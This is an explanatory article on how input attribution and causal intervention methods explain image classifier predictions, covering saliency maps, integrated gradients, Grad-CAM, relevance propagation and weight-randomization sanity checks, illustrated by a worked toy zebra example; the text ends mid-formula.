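# Causal intervention and input attribution as explanations of image classifiers

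## What an explanation of an image classifier can measure

An image classifier is a neural network that gives an image a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra", "horse" or "tennis ball", and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores depend on millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell why the network made a particular prediction by looking at them. Researchers have therefore developed ways to explain single predictions after training. Most of these belong to two families. Input attribution assigns each pixel or patch a number for its importance to one prediction, usually computed from gradients, and displays the numbers as a heatmap. Causal intervention changes something in the image or inside the network, runs the network again and records how the score changes.

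Causal intervention and input attribution methods often disagree about the same image, sometimes because one is wrong and sometimes because both are right but measure different quantities. In the second case, a reader who doesn't know which quantity each method measures can draw a false conclusion from a correct number.

### The classifier and its scores

The older of the two dominant designs, the convolutional network, slides small filters over the image. The network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) is typical. Its first layer applies 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, to an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, that shows where in the image the filter responded. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps, and so on. In this network, the second layer responded to corners and edges,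 the third to textures such as mesh, and the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards and dogs. The last layers combine the responses from all positions into class scores. The value of an internal unit is called its activation.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the newer design, the vision transformer (ViT). A ViT cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, the patch token, and the network adds information about the patch's position. One extra token, the classification token, starts from the same learned values for every image. In each layer, an attention step lets every token take in information from every other, and a small network then processes each token separately. After the last layer (the twelfth in the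 paper's smallest model), the network computes the class scores from the classification token alone. Attention mixes information across the whole image from the first layer on, which complicates explanations because a patch token deep in the network no longer describes only its own patch. Convolutional networks mix information more gradually because their filters are local.

The raw score for a class is its logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits S₁, …, S_K into probabilities that add up to one:

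p_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Explanations usually concern the logit of a class rather than its probability. One reason, given by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, is that the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Probabilities also distort the size of an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the logit's initial value. They write about language models, but image classifiers use the same softmax.

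### Derivative or re-run, image or internal state

An explanation of a prediction can use derivatives or re-runs of the network on altered images. A derivative measures how fast the logit would change if one pixel changed by a tiny amount while everything else stayed fixed. One backward pass yields the derivatives for all pixels, so gradient maps take little compute. A re-run measures the effect of a larger change on the logit. Each change requires its own run, and scanning a single image this way takes hundreds, as Bau (2024) notes in *Salience Maps*, a chapter of a course on interpretability.

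A separate decision is what to vary. It can be the image, or it can be an activation inside the network. Either kind of probe works in either place, which makes four combinations:

- the derivative of the logit with respect to pixels, which gives the ordinary gradient saliency map
- the derivative of the logit with respect to an activation
- a re-run with part of the image changed
- a re-run with an activation changed, whether by ablation (replacing it with zero, an average or a value from another image) or by activation patching, which copies it from the run on one image into the run on another

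Input attribution can itself use causal intervention, although people often merge the two decisions by equating attribution with gradients on pixels and causal intervention with changes inside the network. Occlusion is one example. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The resulting heatmap looks much like a saliency map, but every value in it comes from an intervention on the input. In *Explaining by Removing* (2020), Covert, Lundberg and Lee count 26 explanation methods that simulate the removal of features, among them widely used attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME. These methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they analyse and how they summarise a feature's influence.

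The result of occluding an image also depends on where one measures the effect. Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of images with a grey square and measured the effect both at the class output and in the most active feature map of the fifth layer. For a picture of a car, that feature map responded most strongly to text on the bodywork, while the class probability depended most on the wheel. Readers therefore need to know where the effect was measured as well as how the image was occluded.

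*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes attribution from causal effects and warns that most attribution methods, including all gradient-based ones, compute associations relative to a chosen reference. These associations are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Re-running the network on an altered image avoids part of this problem. If someone blanks out the grass in a photograph and the zebra logit falls, the grass pixels raised that logit in that image, compared with that blank. This is a causal fact about the network, but it doesn't show whether grass has anything to do with zebras.

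### Four questions

*xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), a survey of explainable computer vision, introduces saliency maps as an answer to "Where does the model look?" This question is popular but too vague to answer by computation. It can mean at least four more precise questions.

*Sensitivity* is how much a small change to part of the image would change the score, and the derivative measures it directly. Simonyan and colleagues explain that a large derivative marks a pixel that needs to change least to affect the score most. They also expect these pixels to lie on the object, but that is a guess about images and does not follow from the definition. By contrast, *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) separates directions of high and low local sensitivity around an image and cautions against treating them as a segmentation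 of the causally relevant content. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) uses "sensitivity" differently, for the effect of deleting the top-ranked features. Others call this comprehensiveness, and it belongs under necessity below.

*Share*: how does the score divide among the inputs? A division needs a total, and the total is the difference between the score for the image x and the score for a reference x′, a neutral image that stands for the absence of the features. The contributions φᵢ have to add up to that difference:

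Σᵢ φᵢ = S(x) − S(x′)

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) calls this property summation-to-delta; it is also known as completeness. It does not determine how the total is divided among the features, and several rules satisfy it. Integrated gradients adds up derivatives along a path from the reference to the image. The Shapley value, from game theory, inserts the features one at a time in every possible order and averages the change in output each one causes.

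*Necessity*: does the score fall when this part goes? *Sufficiency*: does the score rise when this part alone is present? Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, hold that all successful explanations are built from these two notions, and they recall the definitions of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Let x and y stand for the presence of a feature and of an outcome, and x′ and y′ for their absence. Then

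nec(x, y) = P(y′ under x′ | x, y)

suf(x, y) = P(y under x | x′, y′)

Testing whether a feature is necessary for an outcome means removing it from a case in which both are present. Testing whether it is sufficient means adding it to a case in which both are absent. Because the two tests start from different cases, a feature can pass one and fail the other.

Both experiments, like the division into shares, depend on what counts as the absence of part of an image. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" The choice can change the result. In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024), Bharti and colleagues trained a classifier to detect smiles in portraits and found that the mouth region was sufficient for the prediction. They then removed that region and had a generative model fill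 it in. The redrawn faces still smiled, because the rest of the face implied a smile, and the classifier's prediction did not change. The mouth was therefore not necessary relative to that reference. Covering the mouth with a plain grey patch might well give a different result.

### A zebra score worked through

Suppose that a classifier's zebra logit depends on three patches of a photograph. Patches a and b show stripes, and patch c shows grass. Each variable runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and

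S = min(1, a + b) + 0.5c

The first term is a hidden unit, h = min(1, a + b), which detects stripes and cannot exceed 1 however much striping the image contains. In the photograph, a = b = c = 1, so h = 1 and S = 1.5. The reference is a blank image, for which a, b, c and S are all 0. The stripe detector is adapted from a small network that Shrikumar and colleagues used to show that gradients and single perturbations can fail at the same time.

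| Measurement | Stripes a | Stripes b | Grass c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (sensitivity) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Deletion of one patch (necessity) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Insertion into a blank (sufficiency) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share, against a blank | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At the photograph, the gradient with respect to a and b is zero because a + b equals 2, which is above the cap of 1. Dimming one patch slightly lowers the sum to 1.99, but h stays at 1. The grass term has no cap, and its slope is 0.5 everywhere.

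Deletion sets one patch to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Deleting either a or b alone leaves a sum of 1, and does not change h from 1 or the score from 1.5. Deleting c lowers the score by 0.5, to 1.0.

Insertion starts from the blank image. Adding only a raises both h and the score from 0 to 1, as does adding only b. Adding only the grass gives a score of 0.5.

Each patch's share is the average amount it adds when the patches are inserted in random order. The first stripe patch inserted adds 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first half the time, so each averages 0.5. Grass always adds 0.5. The three shares add up to 1.5, as they must. Integrated gradients gives the same split here because, on the straight path from the blank to the photograph, the slope for each of a and b is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second.

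Depending on the method, grass is the only patch that matters, the least important of the three, or exactly as important as each stripe patch. All of these rankings follow from correct arithmetic on one known, noise-free formula, and they differ because the methods measure different things. Someone who saw only the first two rows would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores stripes and has learned a shortcut, a background cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the thing to be recognised. The classifier does use grass, which may be worth fixing, but two thirds of the logit comes from stripes.

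The agreement between gradient and deletion is also less reassuring than it looks, because they give zero for different reasons. The gradient is zero because the function is flat near the photograph, while deletion gives zero because the other stripe patch makes up for the loss. The two methods differ when the stripes are fainter, with a = b = 0.6. The sum is then 1.2 and the gradient is still zero, but deleting a leaves h at 0.6, a drop of 0.4. Even the steady 0.5 for grass is partly a coincidence of units. The gradient is a rate and deletion measures a total change, so they match only because c equals 1. If c could be 3, the gradient would still be 0.5, but deletion would give 1.5.

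Deleting a and b together lowers the classifier's output by 1.0, so an investigator who tests the pair will find the stripes. But it is hard to know which sets of patches to test, because a vision transformer with 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹ possible sets. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) discusses the general problem with an old example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone would have broken it. Without one of the throws, the bottle still breaks, so removing one cause at a time reveals no cause.

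### What the hidden unit adds

An investigator with access to the network's internals can set h to 0 without changing the image. The score then falls by 1.0, from 1.5 to 0.5. This shows that the stripes make the largest contribution to the score, which no single deletion could reveal. Mueller's notion of a causal bottleneck explains this result. Everything that a and b contribute to the score has to pass through h, so once h is 0, neither patch can compensate for the other.

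This intervention does not show where in the image the evidence lay. The unit h has the value 1 when only patch a is striped, when only b is, and when both are, and the measured effect is 1.0 in all three cases. To locate the evidence, the investigator has to change the patches and watch h, but the earlier redundancy returns, because deleting a alone leaves h at 1 when both are striped. In a real network, the investigator also needs further images to establish what the unit responds to. Heatmaps highlight a location but do not show what the network detects there. As Nguyen and colleagues remark, a highlighted region may represent "bird beak" or only "bright area".

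Working inside the network does not by itself explain the success at h. The derivative of S with respect to h is 1, so even the derivative gives the right size there. One step earlier, at the uncapped sum u = a + b, the derivative is zero again, although setting u to 0 lowers S by 1.0. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) gives the example of a network that doubles its input and then limits the result to 1. The hidden unit before the limit gets a gradient of zero even though the output depends on it. Derivatives miss this kind of dependence wherever a flat stretch lies between the probed quantity and the score.

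### Reversing the logic, and real classifiers

The stripe detector behaves like an OR gate, because either patch is enough. If it needed both, with h = a × b, the gradient at the photograph would be 1 for each stripe patch, deleting either would lower the output by 1, and inserting either into a blank would add nothing. This would reverse every stripe entry in the first three rows of the table. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same reversal for activations. Restoring one component at a time finds both inputs of an OR gate and misses those of an AND gate, and corrupting one at a time does the opposite. Since nobody knows beforehand which kind of gate a network contains, Mueller recommends both removing a component where it is active and injecting it where it is not.

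Sarpong and Commey use the product to show how much shares depend on the reference. With (0, 0) as the reference, each factor gets one half. With (1, 0), where the first factor is already present, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Similarly, for the zebra score, if the reference image already has stripes in b, the share of a drops from 0.5 to 0.

Flat stretches are common outside toy formulas, but full redundancy is probably less so. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) took Inception, a widely used convolutional network, and scaled the brightness of images from zero up to its actual value. For most images, the score of the top class had levelled off by about a fifth of full brightness. This explains why gradients at the full image can be tiny, but it does not show that separate patches can replace one another. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) comes closer to the zebra case. It used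 optimisation to generate two image features for a network, such that either alone produced the same output as both, and removing one changed nothing. It argues that an attribution should credit the two equally, as the shares in the table do. A network can therefore contain the zebra's logic, but these features were generated specifically to show it. Mueller, writing about large language models, cautions that nobody had yet demonstrated full redundancy of this kind in them, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so that each has a measurable effect. The faint stripes with a = b = 0.6 are probably more typical, and there deletion finds the patches but understates their contribution.

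The clearest natural case is a network that detects haemorrhages in CT scans of the brain, which Bharti and colleagues examined. They call a set of pixels sufficient if keeping it and replacing the rest holds the output within a tolerance ε of the original. They call a set necessary if replacing it brings the output within ε of the output for the reference alone, which is a stronger requirement than a drop in the score. For the zebra, with ε = 0.5, the smallest sufficient set is one stripe patch, and the smallest necessary set is both patches. Similarly, in scans with several haemorrhages, the sufficient set covered one or two of them and never all, while the necessary set included at least part of every one.

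They also tested four existing attribution methods, including integrated gradients, on 20 scans by keeping only the highest-scoring pixels. Many of the resulting pixel sets were sufficient, but none was necessary. Only the masks that the researchers had optimised for necessity passed that test. The sample is small and the criterion is their own, so the results can't be used to rank the methods in general. For a radiologist reading such a heatmap, they suggest that the marked bleed may well have been enough for the prediction, but an unmarked one elsewhere in the scan may have been enough as well.

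## Computing a gradient-based saliency map

Computing a saliency map involves four choices: the output to explain, the layer at which to take derivatives, the rule that turns derivatives into scores, and the way to display the scores. Each choice discards some information, so changing any of them can change the map of the same prediction. Most of the rules date from 2013 to 2017 and are still in use. Later work has mainly changed how derivatives propagate back through vision transformers, where the older rules work poorly.

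### The output and the layer

The usual output to explain is the logit of the predicted class. The probability is a riskier choice, because the derivative of the softmax is

∂p_c/∂xᵢ = p_c (∂S_c/∂xᵢ − Σ_k p_k ∂S_k/∂xᵢ)

When the classifier assigns class c a probability p_c close to 1, the sum in the brackets nearly equals the term before it. The gradient is then close to zero at every pixel, even if the logit depends strongly on the image. The gradient also depends on the logits of the other classes.

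A third option is the difference between two logits, such as S_zebra − S_horse, which is suited to explaining why the network chose zebra over horse. If grass adds 0.5c to both logits, the gradient with respect to c is 0.5 for the zebra logit but 0 for the difference. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, drew maps of this kind for images that contain two objects, but they scaled each class's map to a common range before subtracting. Scaling makes the colours comparable, but the result is no longer the gradient of the logit difference.

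Derivatives with respect to pixels give the finest map. Derivatives at a deep layer give a coarser map, but the units there respond to parts of objects rather than edges. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) expected the last convolutional layer to offer the best compromise, because the layers after it discard information about position.

### The plain gradient and gradient × input

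The oldest rule uses the derivative as it stands. Simonyan and colleagues justified it by analogy with a linear classifier, whose weights directly give the importance of each pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image x₀ a linear function approximates it:

S(x) ≈ wᵀx + b, where w = ∂S/∂x at x₀

A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel. Taking the largest absolute value gives each pixel a single score but discards the sign, so the map does not show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the logit.

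Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. For a linear score without a constant term, each product is the pixel's exact contribution, and the products add up to the score. For the zebra score, S = min(1, a + b) + 0.5c with a = b = c = 1, the products are (0, 0, 0.5). They add up to 0.5 although the score is 1.5, because a + b is above the cap of 1, where the gradient for the stripes is zero.

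The multiplication also creates problems. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a pixel with value 0 always gets a score of 0. If 0 encodes black, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Edges in the photograph also appear in the product even where the gradient has none, so a map can look sharp only because the photograph is sharp.

### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivative fluctuates over distances too small to matter. They moved in small steps from one image to another that looked identical to a human. The classification stayed correct all the way, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of n noisy copies of the image:

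M(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ ∇S(x + εⱼ), with εⱼ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

On an Inception network, noise with a σ of 10–20% of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and averaging over more than 50 noisy copies of the image changed little. These results were judged by eye on a few example images. The SmoothGrad paper acknowledges that the speckle might reflect what the network really does, so a cleaner map is not necessarily more accurate.

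Sarpong and Commey explain that averaging the signed gradients over noisy copies of an image gives the exact gradient of the classifier's mean score over those copies. Averaging the gradients' absolute values instead does not give the gradient of any smoothed classifier.

SmoothGrad does little against saturation, the flattening that hides the stripes in the zebra example, unless the image is already near the edge of the flat region. With σ = 0.2, a stripe patch gets a score of about 0.0002, because the noise almost never pushes a + b from 2 to below 1, where the slope is nonzero. With fainter stripes (a = b = 0.6), the sum starts at 1.2, so the noise pushes it below 1 more often and the score is 0.24.

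*AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that the noise also pushes up to 12.6% of pixels outside the valid range, which itself adds speckle. It proposes adaptive sampling to reduce this share. But the original recipe remains common. Bacha and George (2025), for example, used 50 copies and 10% noise in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, addressed saturation directly. Integrated gradients starts from a reference image x′, moves in a straight line to the actual image x and accumulates the gradient on the way:

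IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For the zebra with a blank reference, the image at point α of the path is (α, α, α), and its score is min(1, 2α) + 0.5α. The derivative for each stripe patch is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, while the derivative for grass is 0.5 throughout. The resulting attributions are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which add up to the full score of 1.5. The stripe patches get nonzero attributions because adding more striping raises the score along the first half of the path.

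The pixel attributions sum to S(x) − S(x′) for any reference x′. By the chain rule, the change in S at each point of the path is the sum of the changes due to the individual pixels, and adding these up from x′ to x gives the total change in S.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m points, which introduces an error. With five points, the zebra scores are (0.4, 0.4, 0.5), which add up to 1.3. With 25 points, they are (0.48, 0.48, 0.5), which add up to 1.46. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error below 5%, and they advise users to check the sum and add points if it is off. But when Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, ran integrated gradients with 50 points on seven vision transformers, the scores missed the required total by 6.2 on average. Gradient × input, which is not guaranteed to match that total, missed it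 by 8.3.

The choice of reference is the larger problem. Suppose we replace the blank reference with a lightly blurred copy of the photograph, in which every feature is half present: (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Its score is 1.25, because a + b has already reached the cap. The whole path therefore runs through the flat stretch, and the result is (0, 0, 0.25). These values add up correctly, but the stripes again get zero.

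In real images the colour of the reference matters too. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero wherever the image and the reference have the same value, so a black reference gives a score of zero to the black stripes of a zebra. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows this for the black parts of a killer whale and goes through the alternatives:

- The valid image farthest from the photograph has no matching pixels, but it contains a lot of information about the photograph and so does not represent absence.
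- A blurred copy favours fine detail, because pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change.
- Random noise matches some pixels by chance, which leaves artefacts in the map.

Averaging over many random references removes the artefacts. This variant, expected gradients, still requires someone to choose the distribution from which the references come.

The straight path is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a reference of zero. Along the straight line, x₁ is always smaller, so it gets the whole score of 1, whereas the Shapley value gives each variable one half. They call a preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective. Later variants use different paths. Guided Integrated Gradients first changes the pixels with the smallest derivatives, to avoid steep regions that add noise, and Blur Integrated Gradients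 moves from a heavily blurred image to the sharp one. Sarpong and Commey note that all such paths between the same two images give the same total and differ only in how they divide it.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works at a convolutional layer, usually the last. Let Aᵏ be the k-th feature map of that layer and Z the number of positions in it. The method first averages the gradient over all positions to get one weight per feature map, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

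α_k = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = max(0, Σ_k α_k Aᵏ)

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map, which discards information about where the feature raised or lowered the logit. Suppose that a feature map has activations 2 and 1 at two positions, with gradients +1 and −1. The average gradient is 0, so Grad-CAM gives a blank map for this feature, although the feature raises the logit at the first position and lowers it at the second. HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies gradient and activation at each position before adding up the feature maps, so it gives 2 and −1. The averaging loses nothing in networks that end by averaging each feature map and applying one linear layer, because the gradient is then the same at every position in a feature map.

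Setting negative values to zero removes the evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues did this because without it the maps sometimes highlighted other objects as well.

Third, Grad-CAM loses resolution. In VGG, an older convolutional network, the last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 positions, so each covers 16 by 16 pixels of the image. Software enlarges this grid by interpolation, which produces the smooth blobs in a Grad-CAM picture. In one of the paper's examples, the map locates a cat but is too coarse to show why the network classified it as a tiger cat. To recover the detail, the paper multiplies the map by one from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network. This remedy is doubtful, because Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation maps look much the same after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers.

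Grad-CAM separates classes well. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around objects, the error for the top prediction was 56.5%, against 61.1% for boxes from plain gradients. This error measures how closely the boxes match ones people drew, not whether the maps show what the classifier used. Later variants compute the weights from higher derivatives (Grad-CAM++) or by re-running the network (Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM).

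### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replaces the derivative with a rule for sharing. It starts with the logit at the output and passes it back layer by layer. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is an input's activation and wᵢⱼ is its weight. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by numbers near zero, and the γ-rule counts positive contributions more heavily. For the zebra, the basic rule passes 1 to the stripe detector h and 0.5 to the grass. The detector then splits its 1 equally between the two stripe patches, so the result is again (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), this time from one backward pass.

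But the result can depend on how the network is built. The same stripe detector can take the form h = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b), with identical outputs for every image. In the photograph, the max term is 0, so all of h comes from the constant 1. As *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains, such constants absorb the relevance that reaches them, so both stripe patches now get 0. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection with their own example, in which two networks that compute the same function got different scores under LRP, and also under DeepLIFT, a related method from Shrikumar and colleagues that propagates differences from a reference. Gradients and integrated gradients can't differ in this way, because they depend only on the function.

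### Why vision transformers need different rules

In a small region around almost any image, a convolutional network built from filters and max(0, ·) units is exactly a linear function plus a constant. The gradient × input values and the matching products for the network's biases therefore add up to the logit. Mehri and colleagues show that two kinds of operation in a transformer break this equality.

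Division and multiplication can both make the products of gradient and input add up to something other than the output. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of a token's numbers from each of them and divides by their standard deviation, so it turns both (3, 1) and (6, 2) into (1, −1). Because scaling up a token doesn't change the result, the products of gradient and input add up to zero. With multiplication, the total can be too large. The derivative of x² is 2x, and multiplying by x gives 2x², twice the actual value. Attention computes a weight for every pair of tokens and uses these weights to add up the tokens' content vectors, known as values. It multiplies in the same way as x², because both the weights and the values depend on the image.

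LibraGrad changes only the backward pass, so the classifier's prediction stays the same. It treats the standard deviation in LayerNorm and the attention weights as constants. In activation functions that multiply a number by a gate, it treats the gate as a constant too. Where the network multiplies two branches together, LibraGrad halves the gradient of each. When the standard deviation of (3, 1) is held at 1, the products of input and gradient add up to (1, −1), the actual output.

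The gain was largest for FullGrad+, which adds up gradient × input at every layer and includes the biases. Mehri and colleagues covered patches in order of importance and scored how quickly accuracy fell, with higher scores for a faster fall. Averaged over seven models, random order scored 25.4, integrated gradients 32.1, ordinary FullGrad+ 40.6 and the corrected version 64.2. In a test on one model, correcting for the division in LayerNorm mattered more than correcting for attention, which is usually blamed. Leaving out only the LayerNorm correction lowered the score from 71.7 to 49.9, while leaving out the attention correction lowered it to 65.2.

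The paper describes the improvement as universal, but its results include exceptions. On medical X-rays, the correction lowered the score of gradient × input from 25.5 to 21.6. On the DeiT3-H model, it lowered the agreement between a Grad-CAM variant and object outlines from 60.3 to 46.7.

A corrected gradient is also no longer a derivative of the classifier. The classifier is insensitive to the scale of a token, and the ordinary gradient reflects this correctly. LibraGrad gives up measuring sensitivity so that it can divide the logit into contributions. It also doesn't fix every kind of saturation. In the second version of the stripe detector, it assigns 1 to the bias, 0.5 to the grass and nothing to the stripes, even though this satisfies the paper's condition that all contributions add up to the logit.

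Holding the attention weights constant also gives too little credit to a patch that affects where the network attends but contributes little content itself. AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for transformers, accounts for this effect by propagating relevance through the attention weights. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes how it splits relevance between the attention weights and the values, then passes the weights' share back through the softmax. In the patch-covering test of Mehri and colleagues, AttnLRP averaged 44.9 and corrected gradient × input averaged 45.1, so including the attention weights brought no advantage on average, although the ranking of the two methods varied between models.

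Both approaches have largely displaced attention rollout, an earlier method that multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores the class. Newer work has combined or extended them. *HiLRP* (2026) holds the same LayerNorm and attention terms constant, adds γ-rules for the linear layers and computes relevance with a single backward call. *MambaLIFT* (2026) adapts DeepLIFT to VMamba, a vision network that does not use attention.

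BiCAM, a transformer version of Grad-CAM from *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026), multiplies each patch's attention weight by the product of its value and the gradient, and keeps the sign. For a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" is the reverse. Su and Luo caution that a negative value describes the effect of a tiny change, not of removing the animal. In their tests, the best choice of layers depended on the goal. Using the last 8 of 12 layers matched object outlines better than using all 12 (an overlap of 0.37 against 0.28), but using all 12 did slightly better when they removed patches and measured the effect on the prediction.

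### Drawing the map

A colour pixel still has three scores, and the rule for combining them can change the saliency map. If the scores for red, green and blue are 0.3, −0.3 and 0, their sum is 0 but their largest absolute value is 0.3. Only the sum preserves the total that integrated gradients guarantees.

Whether to keep the sign depends on the images. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures from absolute values on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, because the sign there often reflects only contrast. For example, a dark ball on a bright background gives negative gradients, while a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones. The sign was informative when Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network that grades eye disease from retinal photographs. The edges of lesions got positive scores and their interiors negative ones. From this difference, which absolute values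 would have hidden, they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary.

A few pixels usually have far higher scores than the rest and would leave the map almost black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the scores at the 99th percentile. Capping and rescaling make faint patterns visible, but they also make a map with low scores look as strong as one with high scores, so comparing two images requires the scores from before this step.

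### Cost

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, gradient × input | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1, only as far as the chosen layer |
| Relevance propagation, LibraGrad | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad with 50 copies | 50 | 50 |
| Integrated gradients | 20–300 | 20–300 |

Integrated gradients needs one more forward pass to score the reference, and combining it with SmoothGrad multiplies the number of passes each method needs. Running time and memory also depend on factors other than the number of passes. Su and Luo found that a relevance-propagation method for transformers took 8.4 times as long to run as BiCAM, and it needed much more memory because it stores relevance scores at every layer.

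These methods still take much less computation than a search through altered images. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a greedy search that repeatedly adds whichever region raises the score most. Ranking all the regions of an image divided into 64 takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 forward passes. The regions also have to be fixed beforehand, and a poor division can split an object into parts that each have little effect alone. A plain gradient needs no regions and scores each of the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image with one backward pass. However, Gu and colleagues note that it requires access to the network's internals.

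## Checking whether a saliency map reflects the model

Saliency methods produce a map for any network, including one that has learned nothing. A map that highlights the right object is therefore weak evidence about how the classifier works. Users can test a method by randomizing the network's weights, by shifting its logits without changing any prediction, or by planting a cue in the training data and looking for it in the map. A theorem also limits what users can infer from integrated gradients and Shapley values, even when computed correctly.

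### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues described the best-known test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working from the output down to the first layer, and recomputed the map for the same image. For an Inception network, this took 17 stages. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained. A map that stays the same throughout can't show what the network has learned.

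Randomizing the classifier's weights changed the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient × input were mixed. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline stayed visible after several stages of scrambling the model, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the pixel values. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied the image by random numbers instead of the gradient, the result still resembled the image, especially for sparse images such as handwritten digits.

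"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no network. The two looked strikingly similar, especially for guided backpropagation. A very small network shows how this can happen. It applies one 3 by 3 filter, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The derivative at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. That pattern is the same everywhere in a uniform region and changes at an edge, so edges show up in the gradient even with random weights.

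In a companion test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to fit more than 95% of the training data, which the networks could do only by memorising the labels. Gradient maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten 0, although the network had learned nothing general about zeros. This test requires a full training run, whereas scrambling the weights takes seconds.

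### Objections to the scrambling test

The result depends partly on how one draws the map. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, who showed that their method passes the randomization check if the map keeps the signs of the attributions. This agrees with the original data.

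Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a random network responds to it, and a trained network should too. The two networks' maps can therefore agree even if the saliency method is sensitive to the weights. To test whether such agreement comes from the images or the method, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct map differs from what a random network would highlight. One task placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one.

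These results consist mostly of example maps judged by eye, but they show that guided backpropagation's maps can depend on the network's weights. They don't show that the method is reliable for ordinary photographs of a single object. If the map of such a photograph looks the same for a trained and a random network, it carries no information about the training, whatever the reason. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that the test may be too weak to choose between methods when plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass it.

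Binder and colleagues criticise the use of the test for ranking. Researchers often measure the similarity of two maps A and B with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares them patch by patch and contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

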